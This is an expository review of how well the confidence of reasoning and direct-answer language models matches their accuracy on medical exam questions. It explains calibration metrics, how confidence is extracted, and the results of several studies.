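# Calibration of reasoning models on clinical questions

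## Reasoning models, clinical test questions and the measurement of calibration

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before giving its final answer. A direct-answer model lacks that training, although users can still prompt it to reason step by step. Answers from both kinds of model can come with a confidence level. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Among answers with 80% confidence, for example, a well-calibrated model gets 80% right. Since late 2024, researchers have used medical exam questions to test whether the long chain of thought improves calibration or raises confidence in wrong answers.

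A doctor has less reason to check a wrong answer when the model reports 97% confidence in it than when it reports 60%. A hospital system that sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician would not send the 97% answer for review. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, identify unsafe recommendations as the danger of overconfidence. Underconfidence is also harmful, because an assistant that marks sound answers as doubtful is less useful and loses its users' trust.

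### Training to reason and prompting to reason

The older way to get worked steps from a language model is to ask for them. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. They then gave the model the question and its written reasoning in a second prompt and asked for only the answer. Another version puts a few solved examples, including their steps, before the question. Both versions change only the input and leave the model's weights, the numbers set by training, as they were.

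Developers of a reasoning model change the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of how in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model and applied reinforcement learning, a method that makes an output more likely in future if it earns a reward. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program then gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The training compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

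$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ became more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 reach the correct answer, each correct attempt has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

No reward depended on the content of the reasoning, but the outputs still grew steadily longer during training, up to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and filled with checks, second attempts and the word "wait". DeepSeek called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages: a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, more reinforcement learning, ordinary training on selected outputs, and a last round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek then used the large model to teach smaller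 ones to reason, a process called distillation, so a model can also learn to reason this way from worked examples.

None of the rewards that DeepSeek describes scored a statement of confidence, which matters for calibration. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model reached it by a lucky guess or by sound derivation. The questions with automatically checkable answers also came from mathematics, programming and logic rather than medicine. Training of this kind could make a model a better judge of its own answers, because it gets into the habit of checking them, or it could inflate the model's confidence in an answer, because the model writes thousands of tokens in support of it.

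A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Some providers show it in full, while others hide it or show a summary. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens a model may use for its trace. A larger budget allows a longer trace but does not necessarily produce one. Developers may also limit output length during training. DeepSeek capped each output at 32,768 tokens for most of the R1-Zero training run and then doubled the cap, and output length jumped at that point.

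### The medical question sets

Measuring calibration requires many questions with known answers, and exams are the easiest source of them. Researchers often use four multiple-choice sets, all of which count a model's answer as correct if it matches the answer key.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA, which has questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them for testing, taken with their answers from real medical licensing exams and free online mock tests. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four, though some versions keep five. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. The average question is about 117 tokens long. *How Reliable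 are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) classifies 552 of 1,000 sampled US questions as Step 1, which centres on basic science, and 448 as the more clinical Steps 2 and 3.

One vignette, shortened here, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain when urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. He has no fever or sores. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. The answer key lists *Chlamydia*, which often infects men without visible signs and leaves white cells in the urine. To answer correctly, a model has to pick out two or three findings from a paragraph that also mentions diabetes, an insulin pump and a mother with rheumatoid arthritis.

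The questions in *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) are much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens. The dataset has 193,155 of them across 21 subjects, each with four options. They come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests by medical professionals. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, dates the exam questions to 1991–2022. The answer key again came with the source material. Pal and colleagues removed questions that had no best answer or that needed an image or a table. They reserved the real exam questions for evaluation, with 6,150 from AIIMS PG in the test set and 4,183 from NEET PG in the development set. Many questions require plain recall, but others require a diagnosis, a treatment or a calculation.

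MMLU-Pro is a harder edition of MMLU, a general exam for language models in 57 subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small models on the old questions and discarded every question that more than four of them got right, which removed 681 of the 1,562 health questions. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote extra wrong options to give each question ten options. Human experts checked the answers, and another model flagged supposedly wrong options that might be correct for the experts to recheck. Across all subjects, the review found 350 wrong answers among roughly 8,000 questions from MMLU, and 1,953 cases in which an option marked wrong was right. The finished set has 818 health questions. Some questions in the whole set have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47.

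Some studies use only the professional medicine questions within the health part. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, counted 166 of these, all patient scenarios, and kept 162 after removing duplicates and damaged items.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MedExQA*, collected 965 questions from free online exams and mock tests in five fields that the other sets neglect: biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. The test set contains 940 of these questions. Each question has four options and two written explanations of the correct answer, and people checked both the questions and the explanations. Laboratory science supplies 377 of the 965 questions and clinical psychology only 111, so a single figure for the whole set gives extra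 weight to laboratory science.

The lowest sensible confidence on a multiple-choice question depends on the number of options. A pure guess has a 25% chance of being right on a MedQA question and about a 10% chance on a ten-option MMLU-Pro question, so a stated confidence of 30% is barely above chance on the first and well above it on the second. Bajwa and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes find the right option from cues in the wording or from test-taking habits, with little clinical reasoning. Much of the material has also been on the open web for years, so a model may have seen a question and its answer during training. Its confidence on such a question may reflect memory and may not carry over to a new patient, to questions written to mislead, or to script concordance questions, which ask how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis.

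### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Each answer $i$ has a confidence $c_i$, from 0 to 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence may be a number the model states, or a score computed from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's reasoning trace. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the share of correct answers.

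The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

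An ECE of 0 means that the two agree in every bin. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is a separate property, namely how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take every pair made of one correct and one wrong answer. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

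$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 70% confidence to the other 20, of which 10 are right.

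| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 0.05 | 72 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95² = 7.4 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.20 | 10 × 0.30² + 10 × 0.70² = 5.8 |

The model is overconfident by 0.05 in the group where it is more sure and by 0.20 in the group where it is less sure, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The Brier score is (7.4 + 5.8) / 100 = 0.132, and more than half of it comes from the eight wrong answers at 95%. For the AUROC, pairing each of the 82 right answers with each of the 18 wrong ones gives 1,476 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them (72 × 10), and 676 are ties (72 × 8 + 10 × 10), which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 338) / 1,476, or 0.72.

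The choice of bins can hide errors. If 18 of the 20 answers at 70% had been right, the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. A single bin containing both groups would have average confidence and accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 0, whereas two bins would still give 0.08. Testoni and Calixto (2025) use ten bins in *Mind the Gap*. The label "overconfident" also depends on such choices. Boie and colleagues apply it to a bin whose accuracy falls below the bin's midpoint, so in a bin from 90% to 100%, a model with 92% confidence and 93% accuracy would count as overconfident although it is slightly underconfident.

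### Why one number is not enough

A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, and its confidence does not help a clinician who has time to check only the doubtful answers. Conversely, if a model gives 99% confidence to 80 right answers and 98% to 20 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but readers see near-certainty on every wrong answer and its ECE with ten bins is about 0.19.

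The Brier score responds to both properties and also to accuracy. The model that gives every answer 90% confidence scores 0.09, better than the 0.132 of the worked example, because it answers more questions correctly. Its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. In the worked example, giving every answer 82% confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, would have scored 0.148. Partly separating right from wrong answers lowers that by 0.026, and miscalibration adds back 0.010. A Brier score of 0 requires full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one, so Testoni and Calixto are imprecise when they write that 0 marks perfect calibration on both the ECE and the Brier score. For some analyses they also average the two scores, which can make a more accurate model look better calibrated than it is.

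High accuracy makes these measures less reliable, because they depend heavily on wrong answers and an accurate model gives few of them. A model with 95% accuracy gets about 64 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions wrong. At 90% accuracy, it gets about 16 of the 162 professional medicine scenarios wrong. In a sample of 100 questions from one specialty, a model with 95% accuracy gives only five wrong answers. Each then determines a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by about 0.2.

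Small samples also distort the ECE. In the worked example, a model whose 70% confidence was perfectly calibrated would still get ten or fewer of 20 answers correct about one time in twenty, so chance alone could produce the whole 20-point gap. The formula takes absolute values, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel between bins, and even a well-calibrated model will show an ECE above 0 in a small sample. Easy questions can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. A model that reports 99% confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.04 where its accuracy is 95% and 0.39 where it is 60%, even though it arrives at its confidence in the same way.

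As a model's accuracy rises, mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Suppose the key is wrong on two of 100 questions, and a model that scores 95% answered both correctly. Two of its five recorded errors are then mistakes in the key. The model may well have given those two answers with high confidence, and a calibration study would count them as overconfidence.

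## How confidence is read from a model that reasons before it answers

The ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC all depend on how researchers obtain the confidence value, and different methods can give very different values for the same answer. A model might output a stated confidence of 95% in a diagnosis and assign a probability of 0.999 to that option's letter, yet produce the same diagnosis in only six of ten attempts. A long reasoning trace also affects each value differently, so a finding that reasoning helps or harms calibration applies only to the confidence measure used.

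### A number stated with the answer

The method that takes the least computation is to ask for a confidence rating along with the answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, did this with nine direct-answer models and 2,522 US questions from MedQA. Their prompt asked for the letter of the correct option and a rating from 0 to 100 in two short, fixed sentences, so the rating added only a few tokens. The ratings carried little information, because the models mostly gave multiples of five above 80 whether they were right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 typically stated 100 but answered about 60% of the questions correctly.

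That template left no room for reasoning. A reasoning model writes its trace before stating its confidence, so the stated confidence can reflect what came up in the trace, such as a symptom that fits none of the options. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models with that of non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, which were not specifically medical. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as the trace went on.

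Some variants try to get more detail than a single round number. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the model states a whole probability distribution over possible answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to use the token probabilities of the stated number itself. The model has to write its confidence as a decimal, and a program reads the probability $P(d)$ of each digit $d$ that could follow "0.":

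$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 as the first decimal digit of its confidence, the confidence is calculated from the midpoints of the two digits' ranges as 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. The written number alone would have started with 0.9 and would not have shown the 0.3 probability of a 6.

### A number asked for in a second call

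A researcher can also send the question and the model's answer back to the model and ask how certain the answer is. Testoni and Calixto used only this two-step version, because earlier work had found that confidence numbers stated with the answer were unreliable. The output is again a single number, but the model has to process both the question and the answer again, and a reasoning model may write another full trace before it gives the number.

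When a second call is used to get a reasoning model's confidence, the result depends on how much of the first response that call includes. Users of an open model can include the whole reasoning trace. If the provider hides the trace, users can include only the answer and the short explanation that comes with it, and that explanation may leave out every doubt in the trace.

The explanation a model gives after its reasoning trace can leave out doubts and errors that appear in the trace, as in a DeepSeek-R1-70B response that Testoni and Calixto print. The question describes a tall 28-year-old man with flexible joints and sudden, ripping chest pain, and asks which heart murmur he is likely to have. The trace raises a possible tear in the aorta and, more than once, the objection that the leaking valve this can cause would produce a diastolic murmur, one heard while the heart is filling. The trace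 then dismisses the objection by stating that no option is diastolic, although option B is. The explanation mentions none of this. Its two sentences link the torn aorta to a malformed valve and the valve to a systolic murmur, option C. A second call with only those sentences would omit both the objection and the misread option.

Direct-answer models are poor at rating answers they are given. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five small open models a ready-made answer to a general-knowledge question and let them write only the probability that it was correct. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones and tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers. A reasoning model might do better by working through the question again, but its stated confidence would then reflect the new trace rather than the one that produced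 the answer.

### The probability of the answer token

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible token. On a multiple-choice question, a program can read the probability of the chosen letter. This needs no extra text, but the provider must release the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in May 2024 because their providers did not release them.

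In all nine of the study's direct-answer models, the probability of the answer letter separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. For Llama 3.1-70b, an open model from Meta, the two values were 0.84 and 0.58. This model was right 96% of the time when it gave its letter a probability of at least 99%, and 59% of the time when the probability was lower. Only about 10% of its wrong answers were above this cut-off, whereas 72% were above the best cut-off for stated confidence. The researchers chose both cut-offs on the same questions they then scored, which makes both look better than they would on new questions. Letter probabilities also gave better Brier scores than stated confidence in every model. However, they were still too high overall, and stated confidence had the smaller calibration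 error for some of the larger models.

These models wrote the letter almost immediately, so its probability depended on the question $q$ and a few words of template. In a reasoning model it also depends on the trace $r$. The program reads $P(a \mid q, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question and the one trace that the model happened to write. The probability that the model gives this answer at all is an average over every trace it could have written:

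$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's possible reasoning traces lead to option B and 40% to option C, and that after any trace the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the option the trace reached. A program that reads the probability of the answer letter will record 0.99 whichever trace the model writes, although the model would choose B only about 60% of the time. This probability doesn't include the uncertainty over which trace the model will write, because the trace is already complete when the model writes the letter.

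Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured part of this effect in seven direct-answer models. They asked each model the MMLU questions twice, once for only the letter and once with step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. The ECE rose in five of the seven models, from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama 3.1-8B, but fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They then compared only the questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy is identical on these questions, so only confidence can change the ECE. The ECE rose in all seven models, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

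One of their examples is a medical question about which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The correct answer is bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. In its reasoning, the model wrongly listed all four as symptoms. It then chose bradycardia anyway, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning. In another example, the model gave a wrong option a probability of 94% after a coherent but mistaken argument, whereas the probability after correct reasoning was typically above 99%. These are two hand-picked cases, but they suggest that the probability may still help to rank answers after reasoning, even when almost all the values are too close to 1 to be well calibrated.

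Fu and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason. For reasoning models, the nearest evidence comes from mathematics. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer after each step of the reasoning trace. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this probability mostly stayed near its starting or final level, so the answer tended to settle abruptly. On average the shift came 43–68% of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset, and often after only 13–23% in a Gemma 4 model from Google. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that take both images and text. After the models had reasoned and answered once, the researchers asked them to reason further and answer again, with the earlier text still in the conversation. The probability of the new answer jumped to nearly 1.

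Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. Testoni and Calixto let models write an explanation with the letter, and they scored the whole answer in two ways. One score averages the log-probabilities of its tokens. The other, called G-NLL, adds up their negative log-probabilities:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the text the model wrote before it. For reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto left the trace out of the sum because this gave more reliable values in preliminary checks. The trace still influences any token that follows it. Their prompt told models to begin with the answer letter, and in the printed response of DeepSeek-R1-70B the letter appears both before and after the trace. A letter written before the trace would not depend on it, so the token scores may mix tokens that depend on the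 trace with tokens that do not.

Even small changes to the text before an answer affect its token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The answers had an average token score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it looked better than token probability with the bare question and worse with the original prompt. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens changes the context far more than a reworded prompt does.

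Confidence can also be scored from the trace itself. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages a token-level confidence score over the whole trace and finds higher averages for correct traces. This average can hide a few very uncertain steps, so one version uses the lowest average in any stretch of 2,048 tokens. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested that version on 500 mathematics problems with one small reasoning model. The score mostly reflected the length of the trace, and after accounting for length, it did not predict whether the answer was right.

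The advantage that Bentegeac and colleagues found for token probabilities therefore may not carry over to reasoning models, which they name as a subject for future work. No published study appears to have repeated their exact comparison, between the probability of the answer letter and a numerical confidence stated with the answer, on medical questions with reasoning models. Testoni and Calixto come closest, but they scored whole answers instead of the letter and asked for stated confidence in a second call.

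### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling gets round the dependence on a single trace. The researcher sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each option comes back. A reasoning model writes a new trace each time, so the shares estimate $P(a \mid q)$, the average over traces. The share of the most common option can serve as the confidence. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread:

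$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k \log_2 \hat{p}_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of samples that chose option $k$. Free-text answers would first need to be grouped by meaning, but multiple-choice answers are already grouped by option. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. A split of seven, two and one gives 1.16 bits, and an even split over four options gives the maximum of 2 bits.

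Entropy falls as confidence rises and is on a different scale, so it must be converted to a confidence score before ECE can be computed. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, use $1 - H/\log_2 K$. With four options, this gives the split of seven, two and one a confidence of 0.42, although the leading option has 70% of the votes. The same samples could therefore produce different calibration errors depending on whether researchers use entropy or vote share. Testoni and Calixto do not specify their conversion.

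Han and colleagues gave 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases to three reasoning models from the second half of 2025 and to GPT-4o, a direct-answer model, with 20 runs per case. In the table, stated confidence is the number given with the first answer, agreement is the study's converted entropy, and times are averages per case.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | Time, 1 run | Time, 20 runs |
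|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 71 s | 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 55 s | 18 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 29 s | 13 min |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 6 s | 2 min |

Agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all four models, but it was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers only in Gemini 3 Pro. With 94 cases, the 95% interval around each AUROC extends about 0.1 in either direction, so the other differences could be due to chance. Han and colleagues also multiplied each option's share of the votes by its average stated confidence. This combined score had the highest AUROC in three of the four models, but they devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on others.

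The main drawback is token use. Twenty runs of GPT-5 used about 128,000 tokens per case, compared with about 6,300 for one run. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait but save no tokens. Han and colleagues judged that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

Agreement also fails to reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. GPT-4o gave very consistent answers in this test but got fewer than half of them right, and its agreement had an AUROC only slightly above chance. Results can also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. When Testoni and Calixto raised it from their usual 0.6 to 1.0, most models changed little, but DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated.

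### The measures compared on 1,810 clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto ran the widest of these comparisons on clinical questions, with 1,810 in all. They took 870 from MedQA and MedMCQA, 145 for each of six common specialties (cardiology, gastroenterology, infectious diseases, neurology, obstetrics and gynaecology, and paediatrics). The other 940 were the MedExQA test questions, which cover five less-studied fields. They also sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition, with the help of a language model whose labels matched a human's on 94 of 100 checked questions.

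Ten open models answered the questions. Eight were direct-answer models, two of which had extra biomedical training, and the other two were reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. s1.1-32B has 32 billion parameters and also learned from worked reasoning. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and neither went through the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1. For semantic entropy, each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time so that a preference for one position, such as option A, would not be counted as agreement.

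Across the ten models, semantic entropy gave the best combination of AUROC and ECE. It worked well even in a model with 3 billion parameters, but less well in the two models from the French company Mistral. Confidence from a second call was more reliable in larger models, though Testoni and Calixto show those results only as points on a chart. They give exact figures for the two reasoning models on a portion of the questions from the six common specialties:

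| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-70B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B, ECE | s1.1-32B, AUROC | s1.1-32B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| G-NLL | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

Semantic entropy performs best on every measure, but it requires ten times as many answers. This result fits the idea that repeated traces reveal uncertainty that a single trace does not show, but it doesn't prove it, because semantic entropy also did better in the direct-answer models. The token scores were also weakened because they cover a full written answer, in which the probabilities of ordinary words dilute that of the letter. Bentegeac and colleagues had found a similar loss in direct-answer models. In Llama 3.1-70b, a score over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter alone.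 The probability of the letter after a trace might therefore do better than the token scores in the table.

Testoni and Calixto also trained a measure on simple features of the reasoning trace, such as its length. This measure performed almost as well as semantic entropy while using only one answer per question. The ranking of models varied between specialties as well.

### Conformal prediction sets

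Conformal prediction produces a set of options instead of a number. The user picks a target, such as 90%, and the sets are meant to include the correct option for that share of questions. The method needs a calibration set of questions with known answers.

Testoni and Calixto used 320 calibration questions for each of the six common specialties and sampled 20 answers to each. The score of a question is 1 minus the share of samples that chose the correct option. If 17 of 20 samples correctly name the pancreas as the source of insulin, the score is 0.15. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the value that 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times, and the set contains every option $o$ with enough votes:

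$$C(q) = \{\,o : 1 - \hat{p}(o) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

DeepSeek-R1-70B had a threshold of 0.75, so an option needed at least 5 of the 20 votes to enter the set. The test used the 870 questions from the common specialties and one 70-billion-parameter model of each type.

| Model | Votes needed | Sets with the correct option | Options per set | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
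| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 5 of 20 | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 4 of 20 | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 7 of 20 | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% |

The reasoning model exceeded the target with small sets. Llama-3.1-70B missed it by 4.5 points, a gap too large to be chance on 870 questions. The method guarantees its target only if new questions resemble the calibration questions, and for this model they were evidently not similar enough. Testoni and Calixto interpret the shortfall as overconfidence. The same model was well calibrated when its confidence was measured by semantic entropy, so a good ECE does not ensure reliable sets.

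A set with two diagnoses gives a clinician a shortlist. Unlike a single percentage, it shows which alternative the model often gave, and so which test might tell the two apart. A set with one diagnosis means only that no other option got enough votes, not that the diagnosis is certain. The sets from DeepSeek-R1-70B averaged 1.18 options, so at least 82% of them contained a single option. If all the model's misses fell among those, about 8% of the single-option sets would be wrong.

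The 90% target is an average over many questions, so the chance that a set contains the right answer can be lower for an individual question or a difficult group of patients. For a reasoning model, this method also requires the most computation of those described here. Calibration alone took 38,400 sampled answers per model (6 × 320 × 20), each with its own trace. A hospital would need to repeat the calibration with its own cases, because the guarantee for exam questions would not apply to its patients. Someone would first have to list the possible diagnoses, which exam questions already provide.

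## Reasoning-trained models compared with direct-answer models on medical exams

The stated confidence of direct-answer models hardly differs between right and wrong answers to medical questions. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 such models on 655 questions from official 2023 exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. They had GPT-4 reword each question twice, which made 1,965 in all, and two doctors checked a fifth of the rewordings. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among four options. Half of the models appear here:

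| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Omar and colleagues report that models were 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, with GPT-4o having the largest gap. But their figures have a wider range. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points more confident when right, and four of the weaker models were slightly more confident when wrong. Either way, the gap is too small to help a doctor decide which answers to check. The models differed far more in overall confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points, while GPT-3.5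 was overconfident by 33.

A reasoning model could do better than this for three reasons. It might be more accurate, which lowers the ECE of any model that always states high confidence. It might use the confidence scale differently, such as stating 85% where another model states 95%. Or it might assess itself better, giving lower confidence to the answers that are wrong. Higher accuracy and a different use of the scale can both lower the ECE without changing the AUROC. Better self-assessment raises the AUROC, and it is the only one of the three that helps a reader find the errors. A finer scale can also raise the AUROC slightly by breaking ties between answers.

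### Six commercial models on MedMCQA

Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 MedMCQA specialties and gave all 2,000 to six models. They first prompted each model for an explanation and the letter of the correct option, then used a second call to get a confidence score from 0 to 100. The wording of the second prompt was confusing because they asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of its answer but defined 100 as definitely certain.

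The accuracy and ECE in the table are averages over the 20 specialties, with the standard deviation between specialties in brackets. The last column gives each model's error rate, which is the ECE it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% (4.7) | 0.060 (0.019) | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% (4.3) | 0.063 (0.030) | 0.089 |
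| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% (4.7) | 0.091 (0.038) | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% (4.9) | 0.092 (0.040) | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% (3.3) | 0.094 (0.034) | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% (6.5) | 0.127 (0.063) | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had almost exactly the ECE it would have had by stating 100% confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was roughly half what constant certainty would have given. It had the same accuracy as GPT-5-mini, so its lower ECE must come from how it assigned confidence. Boie and colleagues conclude from the three GPT-5 models that larger models assess themselves better. But GPT-5-nano's ECE was 40% lower than constant certainty would have given, and GPT-5's was only 29% lower, so much of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5-nano comes from its higher accuracy.

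GPT-4o, the only clearly direct-answer model in the study, had the highest ECE. The fairest comparison is with GPT-5-nano, which had an ECE 0.035 lower despite being slightly less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference. That difference is about twice its standard error if the 20 specialties are treated as independent samples, which makes it suggestive at best. The two models also differ in size, age and much of their training. The study reports no AUROC, so we can't tell whether GPT-5-nano's confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones or were just lower overall.

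It is also unclear which of the other models reasoned. Boie and colleagues say that they used default values and do not mention thinking settings. Those defaults probably differed between providers. The GPT-5 models normally reason unless the user limits it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally writes a long reasoning trace only if the user turns that on. Boie and colleagues also don't specify which model in the Gemini 2.5 family they tested. Claude was the best-calibrated model in the table, and it may have answered without extended reasoning. The ranking therefore compares products at their default settings and can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

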